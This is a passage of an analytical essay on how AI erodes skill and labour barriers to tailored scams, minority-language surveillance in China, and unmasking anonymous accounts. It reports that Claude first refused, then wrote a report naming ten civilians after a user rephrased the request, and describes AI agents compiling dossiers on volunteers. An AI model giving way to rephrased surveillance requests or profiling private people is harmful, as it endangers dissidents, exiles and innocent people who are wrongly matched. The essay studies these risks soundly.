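IC3 counts a case as involving AI only when the person complaining mentions it, and most victims have no way of knowing whether a scammer used AI. In 2025 the FBI and its partners contacted 3,780 people who were in the middle of cryptocurrency scams, and 78% had not even realised they were being scammed. If ChatGPT is as common in the compounds as Gressel's interviews suggest, AI plays some part in far more than 2% of romance scams.

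The count could also be too high in places. A complaint about a bogus "AI trading program" mentions AI even if the fraudster never used any. IC3 also includes faked videos of celebrities recommending investments, a bulk attack in which thousands of people see the same video. The $893 million therefore measures neither all fraud that uses AI nor fraud written for one victim.

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how much money people lost because of AI, because a scammer who used ChatGPT to correct his Spanish might have got the money anyway. IC3 received about 17% more complaints than in 2024, on the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That rise doesn't show AI's effect either, because there is no separate count of AI cases from 2024 to compare with the new one.

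IC3's data would probably also miss the effect that the cost example predicts. If tailored fraud becomes profitable at $125, the growth should come from many small thefts. Someone who has lost $150 is much less likely to report it to the FBI than someone who has lost about $20,700, the average loss in the 2025 complaints.

INTERPOL makes the stronger claim that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but its announcement doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. Even if the figure is right, profits can rise because fraud has become cheaper to commit, without victims losing more. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's much-quoted figure of $442 billion for worldwide fraud losses in 2025 covers fraud of every kind, so it doesn't show how much victims lose to AI-enhanced fraud. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* noted that INTERPOL called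 this figure "one estimate" and warned about under-reporting.

The evidence on blackmail is even thinner. IC3 received more than 75,000 complaints in 2025 about sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, but reported them separately from its AI figures. INTERPOL found that gangs are building sextortion into romance and investment scams, often with scripts and AI-generated content. Using a script on many victims differs from searching one person's private files for a secret, as Carlini and colleagues did with the Enron emails. There seem to be no public figures on how often criminals search private individuals' files this way.

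### Moving the money

The figures are clearer on what happens after a victim pays. In 2025 an IC3 team tried to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion across 3,900 cases, and banks froze 58% of the money. If banks recovered that share of every theft, the threshold in the AI example would rise from $125 to about $300. But the team handled only a small part of the year's losses, and its success depended on hearing about the theft in time.

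Fraud gangs increasingly work with specialist money launderers, according to INTERPOL. This would be consistent with persuading victims having become easier than moving their money, although a growing criminal trade might specialise anyway. The same launderer can serve many gangs, so the police also have a smaller group of people to look for.

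## Surveillance in languages few analysts can read

Surveillance also runs short of skilled labour, because recording people takes much less work than listening to the recordings. The shortage is worst when the people under surveillance speak a language few analysts know. Some communities have had a good deal of privacy for this reason alone.

### From a recording to a decision

Before an intelligence agency can use a recorded phone call, someone has to identify the language, transcribe the call or take notes on it, and translate the parts that look important. An analyst then decides whether any of it matters. If an agency records twice as many calls without hiring more translators, the extra recordings pile up untranslated.

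Translators often have to judge for themselves which calls are worth passing on. According to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), an audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general, the FBI's linguists needed cultural knowledge as well as fluency to do this, because people who suspect that someone is listening speak in hints and code words.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI's language budget more than tripled, to nearly $70 million a year, and its number of linguists grew from 883 to 1,214. But the material it collected in the main counterterrorism languages also grew over two years, with audio up 45% and text up more than sixfold. The table covers October 2001 to December 2003.

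| Languages used mainly for | Hours recorded | Hours nobody reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterterrorism | 617,331 | 123,638 | 20% |
| Counterintelligence | 974,694 | 370,840 | 38% |
| Other cases of these two kinds | 83,243 | 5,133 | 6% |
| Total | 1,675,268 | 499,611 | 30% |

At the rate its linguists were working, the FBI would have needed very roughly 500 more of them to listen to everything it recorded. More than 20,000 people applied within a month of a public appeal by its director, but the FBI needed people who knew Pashto and could be trusted with secrets. Vetting eliminated over 90% of the contract linguists it processed, and those who passed had waited about 13 months.

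The computers made room by deleting old files from the working system, including some recordings that no one had heard yet. At three of the eight offices the auditors tested, the unheard recordings may have included Al Qaeda calls. Archived copies existed, but the archive did not show which calls a linguist had already reviewed.

Fine (2010), then the inspector general, told Congress in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation* that the raw count of unreviewed audio in counterterrorism cases had risen from about 8,600 hours in 2003 to nearly 47,000 by 2008. This count is by case, so it does not match the table, which is by language. The FBI put the true backlog at 4,770 hours, after removing duplicates, English recordings and closed cases. Fine thought the true figure was somewhere between the two. By then the FBI had slightly fewer linguists than in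 2005, took 19 months to hire a contractor, and had met its hiring target in only two of 14 critical languages. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, gives wider totals from the same audit, which show that the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours recorded between 2006 and 2008.

Many of those hours were probably worthless, and the auditors acknowledged that some were not in a foreign language. But the FBI said it could go back to archived material if a case warranted it and linguists were available. A backlog therefore protects people only until somebody finds a cheaper way to work through it. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per hour of audio, software could transcribe all 499,611 unreviewed hours for about half a million dollars, less than 1% of the FBI's yearly language budget. A government that has stored ten years of calls in a language it could not handle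 may eventually be able to search all of them.

### China's minority languages

China's censorship has faced the same shortage. Tens of thousands of people have worked in monitoring Chinese public opinion, but they struggled to keep up with the volume of online conversation, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). AI now does much of this work for posts in Chinese but has been much less useful for the country's other languages.

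The most detailed public account is *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It cites official figures of 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans among China's 1.4 billion people. Companies have little commercial reason to build models for so few people, and the institute found that large commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek, were poor at these languages. Chinese-language censorship systems therefore cannot filter what millions of people post in them.

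Uyghur and Tibetan are low-resource languages, meaning there is little digitised text or speech to train AI on. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource.

A 2022 white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence described the language barrier as a security problem. It called the difficulty of communicating across the many languages of the countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, "a major constraint on counterterrorism, maintaining stability, and intelligence".

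*How Russia's minority languages allow candid talk on war* (Iskakov, 2026) reports that residents of Russia's ethnic republics still rely on this barrier, criticising the war in Ukraine on social media in their own languages to get around censorship. Daria Talanova of Novaya Gazeta Europe found this by analysing hundreds of thousands of comments on platforms such as VKontakte and Telegram. If a news organisation can study that many comments, a security service probably can too.

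### What is in use and what is planned

The clearest evidence of minority-language censorship in use concerns human reviewers. The Australian institute looked at 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025. Most required little more than a bachelor's degree, and the most common salaries were equivalent to $420 to $840 a month. Employers still wanted people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan. They also expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes and new coded phrases, which helps fix the weaknesses that reviewers are hired to make up for.

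Police in these regions also have a great deal of technology that does not depend on language. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) traces what the authorities bought in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and describes a system of high-resolution cameras, biometric data collection and predictive policing. The study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Cameras can recognise people's faces whatever language they speak, so the language barrier has protected what people say much better than it has protected their movements.

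Public tenders and official projects show that the state is investing in language models, but not always for what purpose. In June 2025, Lhasa authorities announced a project to develop Tibetan models, with "long-term stability" among its aims. That September, the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state telecom company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto Huawei servers. Some version of the model must already have existed, but the tender does not show that the police use it. In November 2025, China announced a Tibetan model that still needed official registration, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025). Work on DeepZang, a Tibetan AI system, was speeding up by the following autumn, according to Phayul's *China accelerates DeepZang AI upgrades under ‘ethnic integration’ agenda* (2026).

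Research programmes are more explicit about surveillance. In 2023 China's education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory collects posts in these languages, including pictures and videos, and analyses the feelings they express. It says it will eventually build a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control" that monitors discussions, issues early warnings and supports decisions. It has also arranged for six regional universities to share language data. This is good evidence of what the state wants, but it does not show that the platform works or that the police have it.

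OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a banned user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people the authorities considered high-risk. Another banned user asked for help with promotional materials for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that any government entity had used either tool, and neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself.

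OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which a group of accounts, probably based in China, wrote sales pitches for a tool to find online calls for protests about human rights in China. One account also used ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to run the tool. The group claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify this, and the group had reason to exaggerate because it was trying to sell the tool.

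Actual intelligence work with AI has since come to light. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a suspected operation aligned with the Chinese government had misused Claude from December 2025. The disclosure makes it harder to dismiss the earlier proposals as idle plans, but it does not establish that any Chinese agency is using a language model to monitor Tibetan or Uyghur conversations on a large scale.

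China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, gives the authorities more to monitor. Among other things, it makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and requires the deletion and reporting of content that undermines that unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce so broad a law, but that AI cannot yet fully do so in minority languages. They think the state has made progress in building language data that has not reached commercial models. If so, outsiders who test commercial models may underestimate what government laboratories have.

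### How well AI understands these languages

Many of the published figures come from old models. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 207 studies of AI safety and found that only 18 had meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. The paper highlights a test in 19 languages in which GPT-4 followed instructions almost perfectly in English but only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages. It also makes a claim about GPT-5 in Javanese, but the study it cites is from 2024, before GPT-5 came out.

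Newer evidence suggests the gap has narrowed, at least for languages with plenty of written text. In a 2025 password search by Carlini and colleagues, AI did about as well in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English. Tibetan and Uyghur have much less text, so this result may not hold for them.

Lopez and Ottinger report that commercial models would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian in 2026. They treat this as a sign that AI is weak at policing these languages, which is true of the models' refusals. But a model has to know a language reasonably well to write convincing hate speech in it, so the same result may also be weak evidence that a censor could use such a model to read text in these languages.

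Speech adds another source of error, because transcription mistakes carry over into the translation. How much this matters depends on what the listener wants. Suppose, using invented figures, that software gets 95% of words right in English and 80% in a low-resource language, and that its mistakes are independent.

| Invented example | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-word sentence comes out with no mistakes | 60% | 11% |
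| A name that comes up three times comes out right at least once | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The low-resource transcript would be fairly good for searching, though terrible as a basis for translation. Real software does worse than this on names that weren't in its training data, since it may get them wrong every time, and cautious speakers avoid names anyway. But if software could pick out the most promising tenth of the recordings, a translator could skip the rest. AI can therefore ease a shortage of translators well before it can replace them.

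Catching a veiled remark is much harder than finding a name. The FBI's linguists had to know what two people meant by a phrase that sounded innocent. A model trained on little text, most of it formal, is likely to miss such hidden meanings, and police who trusted it might also mistake an innocent phrase for a coded one.

### One set of tools for speakers and police

People who speak small languages want good AI for ordinary reasons, such as dictating a message in Tibetan or translating a textbook into Uyghur. Software that transcribes a dictated message can also transcribe the speaker's phone calls, and a translator that turns Chinese into Uyghur can usually turn Uyghur into Chinese for a police officer. Everyday use and surveillance need the same recordings, dictionaries and example sentences.

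China's own projects show how little separates civilian translation tools from surveillance tools. In 2019 and 2020 a state translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation software for seven minority languages, which an official praised for building bridges between ethnic groups. In 2025 DeepSeek launched a government service platform in the border city of Khorgos that can answer people in Uyghur and Kazakh. Neither project is sinister in itself, and the Australian institute agrees that translation for trade and cultural exchange is not malign. But a security service can use or adapt such tools instead of building its own from scratch.

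A community can withhold its language data only if it controls that data. In China, the state can collect recordings and texts through universities and phone companies even if the speakers object. If Tibetans abroad declined to help build a Tibetan language model, they would go without a useful tool and would not stop the work of the laboratory in Beijing.

The same communities also suffer from AI that works badly in their languages. In the GPT-4 test that Lucas and colleagues describe, the share of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages. This left Hausa, Igbo and Javanese speakers much less protected against AI-written hate speech. The model also refused legitimate requests, including a student's question in Javanese about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, but gave a thoughtful answer to someone who asked in English.

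This happens partly because developers train models to refuse by using a second model, called a reward model, to rate their answers. Lucas and colleagues found that reward models picked the better answer in low-resource languages 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. A developer who relies on such a reward model cannot teach the model much about what to refuse in Hausa.

Automated moderation can make this worse. At least 22 countries require platforms to use it, according to Lucas and colleagues, and classifiers trained on major languages do considerably worse on others. China also makes platforms responsible for what their users post. A company that could be punished for a Uyghur post it failed to understand has good reason to delete anything doubtful. It could then delete harmless posts while leaving threats against its users online.

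### Rare dissidents and false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI will make repression so effective. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in the Journal of Democracy, they argue that officials who use any system to predict who is dangerous face a "calibration dilemma". The system gives each person a risk score, and officials have to choose the score at which they act. If they set it low, they accuse many innocent people, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents.

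The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. The table shows what happens as the system improves, assuming it catches nearly all ten.

| Innocent people it flags by mistake | Number flagged by mistake | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
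| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 50% |

With a 1% error rate, about 999 of every 1,000 people the system flags are innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true for any given error rate, but the table shows how much a lower rate would help. Their argument holds only if something other than a lack of computing power keeps the error rate high.

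They give two reasons to think so. First, people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. They invent slang, move to private chats or leave their phones at home, and the model has to be retrained. Second, officials distort the data. They may hide incidents if their superiors want calm, or invent them if their superiors want vigilance. During a banking scandal in Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A model trained on records like these would partly reproduce what officials found convenient to record.

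Having people check the alarms reduces false accusations but again requires scarce analysts. If each of the 10,000 false alarms took an analyst an hour, checking them would take five or six people working full time for a year. For Tibetan or Uyghur, they would also need to be fluent in the language. Another AI model could do some of the checking, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

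The argument is strong against predicting who will become a dissident, but much weaker against finding people who have already said something forbidden. If someone has posted criticism of the government in Uyghur, the evidence already exists and the software only has to find it. Offences also become more common as laws get broader. Very few people are planning an uprising, but many parents may have told their children something "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can filter predictable content, identify known people and sort leads for human analysts.

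A government may also be willing to accuse innocent people. A 1% error rate applied to 12 million Uyghurs would mean about 120,000 false accusations. The authorities in Xinjiang, who have already detained people arbitrarily, might accept that in order to miss hardly anyone. False accusations can even help them, because people who know they could be accused despite being innocent become more careful about everything they say.

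Anastasopoulos and Lian recognise this. They say a regime has to choose which kind of error it prefers, and that fear of being watched makes people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor. But they think the fear is fragile, because rulers lose track of how angry the public is when frightened people hide their grievances, and visible mistakes destroy the software's reputation for seeing everything. Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy, which the government abandoned in December 2022 after protests in several cities.

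That policy restricted nearly everyone, including the Han Chinese majority. Surveillance of Uyghurs or Tibetans mainly affects those groups, which together make up little more than 1% of the population, so the government has less to fear from their anger. The argument about backlash is therefore least reassuring for the communities that a language barrier has protected. In *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, an earlier article in the same journal, Cevallos (2025) also thinks governments have the advantage, because they have more money and data than activists, who often wait a year or more for help countering a new technology.

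The software makes frequent errors, so it can't reliably identify who opposes the government, but this does little to help the people it flags by mistake.

### Analysts who might refuse

Police states have usually found enough people willing to do surveillance, but finding them is harder when the targets speak a minority language. Most people who read Uyghur well are Uyghurs, so a security service that distrusts Uyghurs has to depend on some of them to read the others' messages. Such an analyst may have relatives among the people whose messages she reads. She can also protect them without openly refusing to do her job, by translating an incriminating remark as a harmless one, and her employer may have nobody able to notice.

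Nobody can count how often analysts quietly let a message pass, because doing so leaves no trace. Leaks are easier to document. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a Mandarin translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked to the press an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the invasion of Iraq. The FBI's slow vetting of translators also reflects how much an agency has to trust them.

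AI reduces that dependence but does not end it. The Australian institute found that people still make the political judgements in Chinese censorship, while AI handles the volume of material. As the software improves, the work moves from reviewers who read individual posts to managers and engineers who design the system. Fewer people then see what the state is doing to any one family, though an engineer who leaked might reveal much more than a reviewer could.

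Developers could train an AI system to refuse such work, as a human analyst might. When one surveillance user asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, it returned only public information, which did not include their identities. But the GPT-4 results suggest that trained refusals are least reliable in low-resource languages, where human analysts were hardest to replace.

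OpenAI also learned about the surveillance proposals because the people who wrote them used its service, so an AI company can sometimes expose what an employee who stays silent would not. But the company can't see work done elsewhere. The code in the Peer Review case mostly named a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and nobody outside a security service would see what the service used that model to read.

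## Putting names to anonymous accounts

Software that finds a forbidden post doesn't always reveal who wrote it, because many people post under invented names. Linking such an account to a real person, which researchers call re-identification, often requires no secret information. Someone who has written online for years has probably mentioned a job, a town, a university and a few hobbies. A patient investigator can look for the one person who fits them all, but most people have never been worth an investigator's time.

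### Practical obscurity

American law calls this kind of protection practical obscurity. The term comes from a dispute over Charles Medico, whom the Pennsylvania Crime Commission had linked to a business dominated by crime figures. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for his rap sheet, a record of arrests, charges and jail terms. The journalists could have got arrest information at local courthouses, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. But in 1989 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FBI could withhold its compilation. According to Schulz's *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, the court accepted that scattered records can be so hard to find that a person has a privacy interest in keeping a compilation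 of them from the public.

That ruling stops the government from handing over a file it has already compiled, but it doesn't stop a stranger from compiling one from public sources. In 1989, that would have meant traveling from courthouse to courthouse.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, but the majority's reason was that police had physically attached the device. Justice Samuel Alito and three others objected to the prolonged tracking itself. Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks used to take a large team, so the police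 would have done it only in an unusually important case.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* what it would cost federal agents to follow one person around the clock for 28 days, not counting equipment.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents in five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
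| Two agents in a car, following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique should count as a violation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. The rule fits the court's decisions. In the 1980s the court let police follow beepers on public roads. Tracking someone with a beeper is less than three times cheaper than following them with five cars, while tracking them with GPS is 770 times cheaper. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

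Their figures also leave out the cost of working out what the journeys meant. Language models lower that cost, and people other than the police can use them.

### From personal traits to names

Re-identification is older than language models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymised Netflix ratings to named people's public film ratings. But these methods needed structured data, such as lists of films and scores. Identifying someone from a thousand rambling forum comments still required a person to read them all.

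Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could do some of that reading. The models inferred from ordinary text, with high accuracy, where people lived, what work they did and how much they earned. These traits narrow the search for a person but don't provide a name. In 2025, researchers who had extracted such traits automatically were still looking for the matching LinkedIn profiles by hand.

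### Matching accounts in bulk

Lermen and colleagues automated the remaining step. Nobody has a list of the true owners of anonymous accounts, and the researchers did not want to unmask people who were hiding, so they tested the method on two kinds of substitute. Some users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, link to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and names, then tested whether AI could match the accounts to the profiles. For Reddit, they split one person's comments into two made-up accounts and tried to match them.

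Precision is the share of the program's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all possible matches that it finds. A program can raise its precision by leaving out low-confidence matches, but then it finds fewer people. The table gives recall at 99% precision, where one match in 100 is wrong. The older method is the researchers' adaptation of the Netflix technique.

| Test | Profiles to match | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with older method |
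|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user's film comments in different forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One Reddit user's comments, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | Near 0% |

The first row slightly overstates the language models' advantage, because the Netflix technique wasn't designed to use careers and home towns. The film test is a fairer comparison, and in it the models identified fewer than 3% of people. They did much better with people who had written more. At a looser 90% precision, the models linked 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

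In a separate test, AI agents with web access tried to identify 338 Hacker News users. They named 226 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which works out to about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

### Were the test accounts too easy?

Someone who puts a LinkedIn link on a forum profile is not trying very hard to hide, and removing the link leaves years of unguarded remarks in place. Lermen and colleagues say that profiles edited this way are much easier to identify than most real pseudonymous accounts. Two halves of one Reddit account also resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one.

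The researchers came closest to a realistic test when they used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agents named 11 people from 33 transcripts. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though nobody has confirmed them. That is 27% of the transcripts, well below the 67% for Hacker News. But scientists describing their research are unusually easy to trace, because they publish it under their own names.

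Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, avoided the problem by using about 15,000 peer reviews whose writers had expected to stay anonymous. The reviews were of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020 and had never been public. One of the researchers had access to the reviewers' names from helping to run the conference, according to the technology writer 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*. Given a single review, with no web access and no list of suspects, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 55% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 22% of the time and a small DeepSeek model 5%.

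That result applies to people who write a great deal. Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the model's training data, and academics publish a lot. Fable also identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a year. A username isn't a real name, but it gives an investigator far more text to work with. People who have rarely written anything in public are at much less risk from this technique.

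### When the search starts with a name

A curious employer or a jealous former partner often starts with a name and wants to find out more about the person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues tested this kind of search on consenting volunteers in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published on 1 December 2026. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes a contest in which three professional investigators and an AI agent answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators, who could use AI themselves, scored 55% after about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per person. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70. The eighteenfold saving at the same score would pass Bankston and Soltani's test, though they designed it for tracking people's movements, and the Fourth Amendment binds only the government.

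The agent also wrote full dossiers on about 140 people, at about $100 each. Volunteers thought a person would have needed 30 hours to produce one. Some dossiers revealed a long-standing anonymous account. In one, the agent exposed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships, and the volunteer said he had thought the affair was "well hidden".

The contest was small, with only seven people, and the investigators could not visit or phone anyone, as they might in a real case. There is also a little evidence about people who take precautions. When the researchers planted mild false clues online about one volunteer, the agent noticed that somebody was trying to mislead it. A test on one volunteer is weak evidence, and a person who had kept two identities strictly apart for years would be harder to identify.

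### Innocent people with the right hobbies

Of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full, 97% found at least one mistake. The agent identified one Facebook account as a volunteer's sister, when a family had made the account for its cat. It also accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could end a career. According to 爱范儿, raters thought that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm. Readers who have just confirmed several surprising facts in a dossier will be inclined to believe its errors too.

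Like predicting who is a dissident, bulk matching produces mostly false alarms when true matches are rare. In Lermen and colleagues' main results, every profile had a true match among the candidates, so the program wasn't tested on profiles without one. If only ten of 10,000 anonymous accounts belonged to a company's staff, a program that wrongly linked 1% of the rest would make about 100 false matches.

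The company could act only on the matches it was most sure of. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if just one account in 10,000 has a match, a cautious program could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That estimate looks too optimistic. To keep that precision, the program could make a false match on only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate.

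False matches matter less to someone who can check them or who loses little from a mistake. A researcher can discard a doubtful name, and a scammer who targets the wrong person loses a few dollars. But an employer looking for the author of a hostile review may fire whoever the software identifies, without checking the match, and that person might never learn why.

### Who gains, and who is easiest to find

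Large intelligence agencies gain the least from any single identification because they already employ investigators and can often make a company in their own country reveal who owns an account. A small state has fewer investigators and little power over a foreign platform. At $1 to $4 an attempt, it could try to identify the owners of all 89,000 Hacker News accounts in the LinkedIn test for $89,000 to $356,000.

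A stalker is trying to identify only one person and may gladly spend 30 hours on it, so the low price matters less to him than the skill. He may also know things about his victim that no stranger would. An employer trying to identify an anonymous reviewer has a short list of suspects, which helps. When Lermen and colleagues cut the candidates from about 89,000 to 1,000, recall at 90% precision rose from 55% to 68%. But if the reviewer was a customer, everyone on the employer's list is innocent. Researching a target in the same way also gives scammers the personal details that make a tailored message convincing.

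People are easiest to identify when they have written a lot under one lasting username and details of their lives also appear online under their real names. Among them, Lermen and colleagues worry most about activists, whistleblowers and survivors of abuse. Some of the risk comes from old posts. Someone who posted carefully by the standards of 2015 cannot delete the copies that other people have made since, and newer models can read those copies too.

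### Use outside the laboratory

Governments have used AI to investigate people, though the published cases mostly involve profiling and monitoring. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had found surveillance systems built with Claude to identify and monitor dissidents. The operations came from China, Iran and west Africa, according to Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026).

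anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises an analysis of the cases by researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital repression. The researchers think AI replaced some of the language skills, intelligence analysts and engineers that such work used to need. An assistant could compile scattered public information about exiles into reports that covered their contacts and likely politics and helped to locate them. In a domestic case, Claude first refused to write a surveillance report but produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. The researchers add that Anthropic's report does not show that any of this led to a physical attack.

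None of these reports describes anyone matching thousands of anonymous accounts to names, as Lermen and colleagues did. It is unclear how reassuring that is, because the individual requests look like ordinary summarising and searching, so Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could reliably detect them.

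## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six cases, people were safer because attackers lacked skill or skilled labour. The cases differ in what the attackers lacked, what would still stop them, and how much harm a successful attack would do. The table's last column shows how strong the public evidence is, as of early December 2026, that the barrier has fallen.

| Case | What was scarce | Attacker | What still stands in the way | Worst outcome | Evidence that the barrier has fallen |
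|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons | Know-how, and specialists the group could trust | Secretive group with money | Finding a dangerous organism, laboratory work, bad management | Mass death | None, since Aum had no AI |
| Novices in the laboratory | Know-how | Beginner, perhaps alone | Materials, manual practice, persistence | Mass death | Strong for written plans, weak for laboratory work |
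| Automated hacking | Know-how for beginners, labour for experts | Criminals, state groups | Well-secured systems, turning access into money | Failure of hospitals or power supplies | Strong for labour, moderate for know-how |
| Tailored scams and blackmail | Labour | Criminal gangs | Moving the money | Ruin of a great many people | Strong for writing messages, weak for extra losses |
| Surveillance in low-resource languages | Labour, and analysts willing to do it | Governments | Lack of training data, veiled speech, false alarms | Persecution of a whole people | Strong that governments want it, weak that they have it |
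| Naming anonymous accounts | Labour, and some know-how | Stalkers, employers, small states | Very little, if the target has written a lot | Imprisonment or death of the person named | Strong in tests, weak for use in bulk |

These ratings go out of date quickly. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI agents lost track of what they were doing during long attacks and could not recover from simple errors without a person. By that autumn, harnesses could recover from many errors by themselves.

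### Text and software first

AI has weakened barriers that consisted of reading, writing and programming more than those that involve manual work, materials or cash. Comparing different crimes is poor evidence for this because the attackers also differ, but the same contrast appears within single cases. Novices with AI were four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices without it, yet they finished the core laboratory sequence no more often. AI can research a scam victim for a few cents, but somebody still has to launder whatever the victim sends.

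A recent South Korean case shows the contrast in one man's work. In October 2026, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations over 13 months. The alleged ringleader started using an AI coding agent and ARTEX at the end of August and broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days, according to 何 (2026) in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*. That leaves about 30 for the year before, so his pace rose roughly seventeenfold.

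This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything else in the hacking evidence, because the same man worked with and without the new tools. But he may have worked longer hours that autumn, and he was not a novice, having learned to hack while running mock attacks for a security company, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

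His income did not rise with his output. The group demanded 360 million won (roughly $250,000) from 38 victims. *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur 210 Dollar* (Parzl, 2026) puts the ransom paid at $210, though this figure comes from a small German news site and needs some caution. If it is right, the group earned at most $3.50 in ransom for each AI-assisted break-in, less than NorForge's criminals spent on a single attempt.

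The pattern has exceptions. Uyghur phone calls can be transcribed into text, but AI has been slow to help with them because it has had few examples to learn from. Growing human cells is manual work, but more than half of Active Site's novices managed it without AI.

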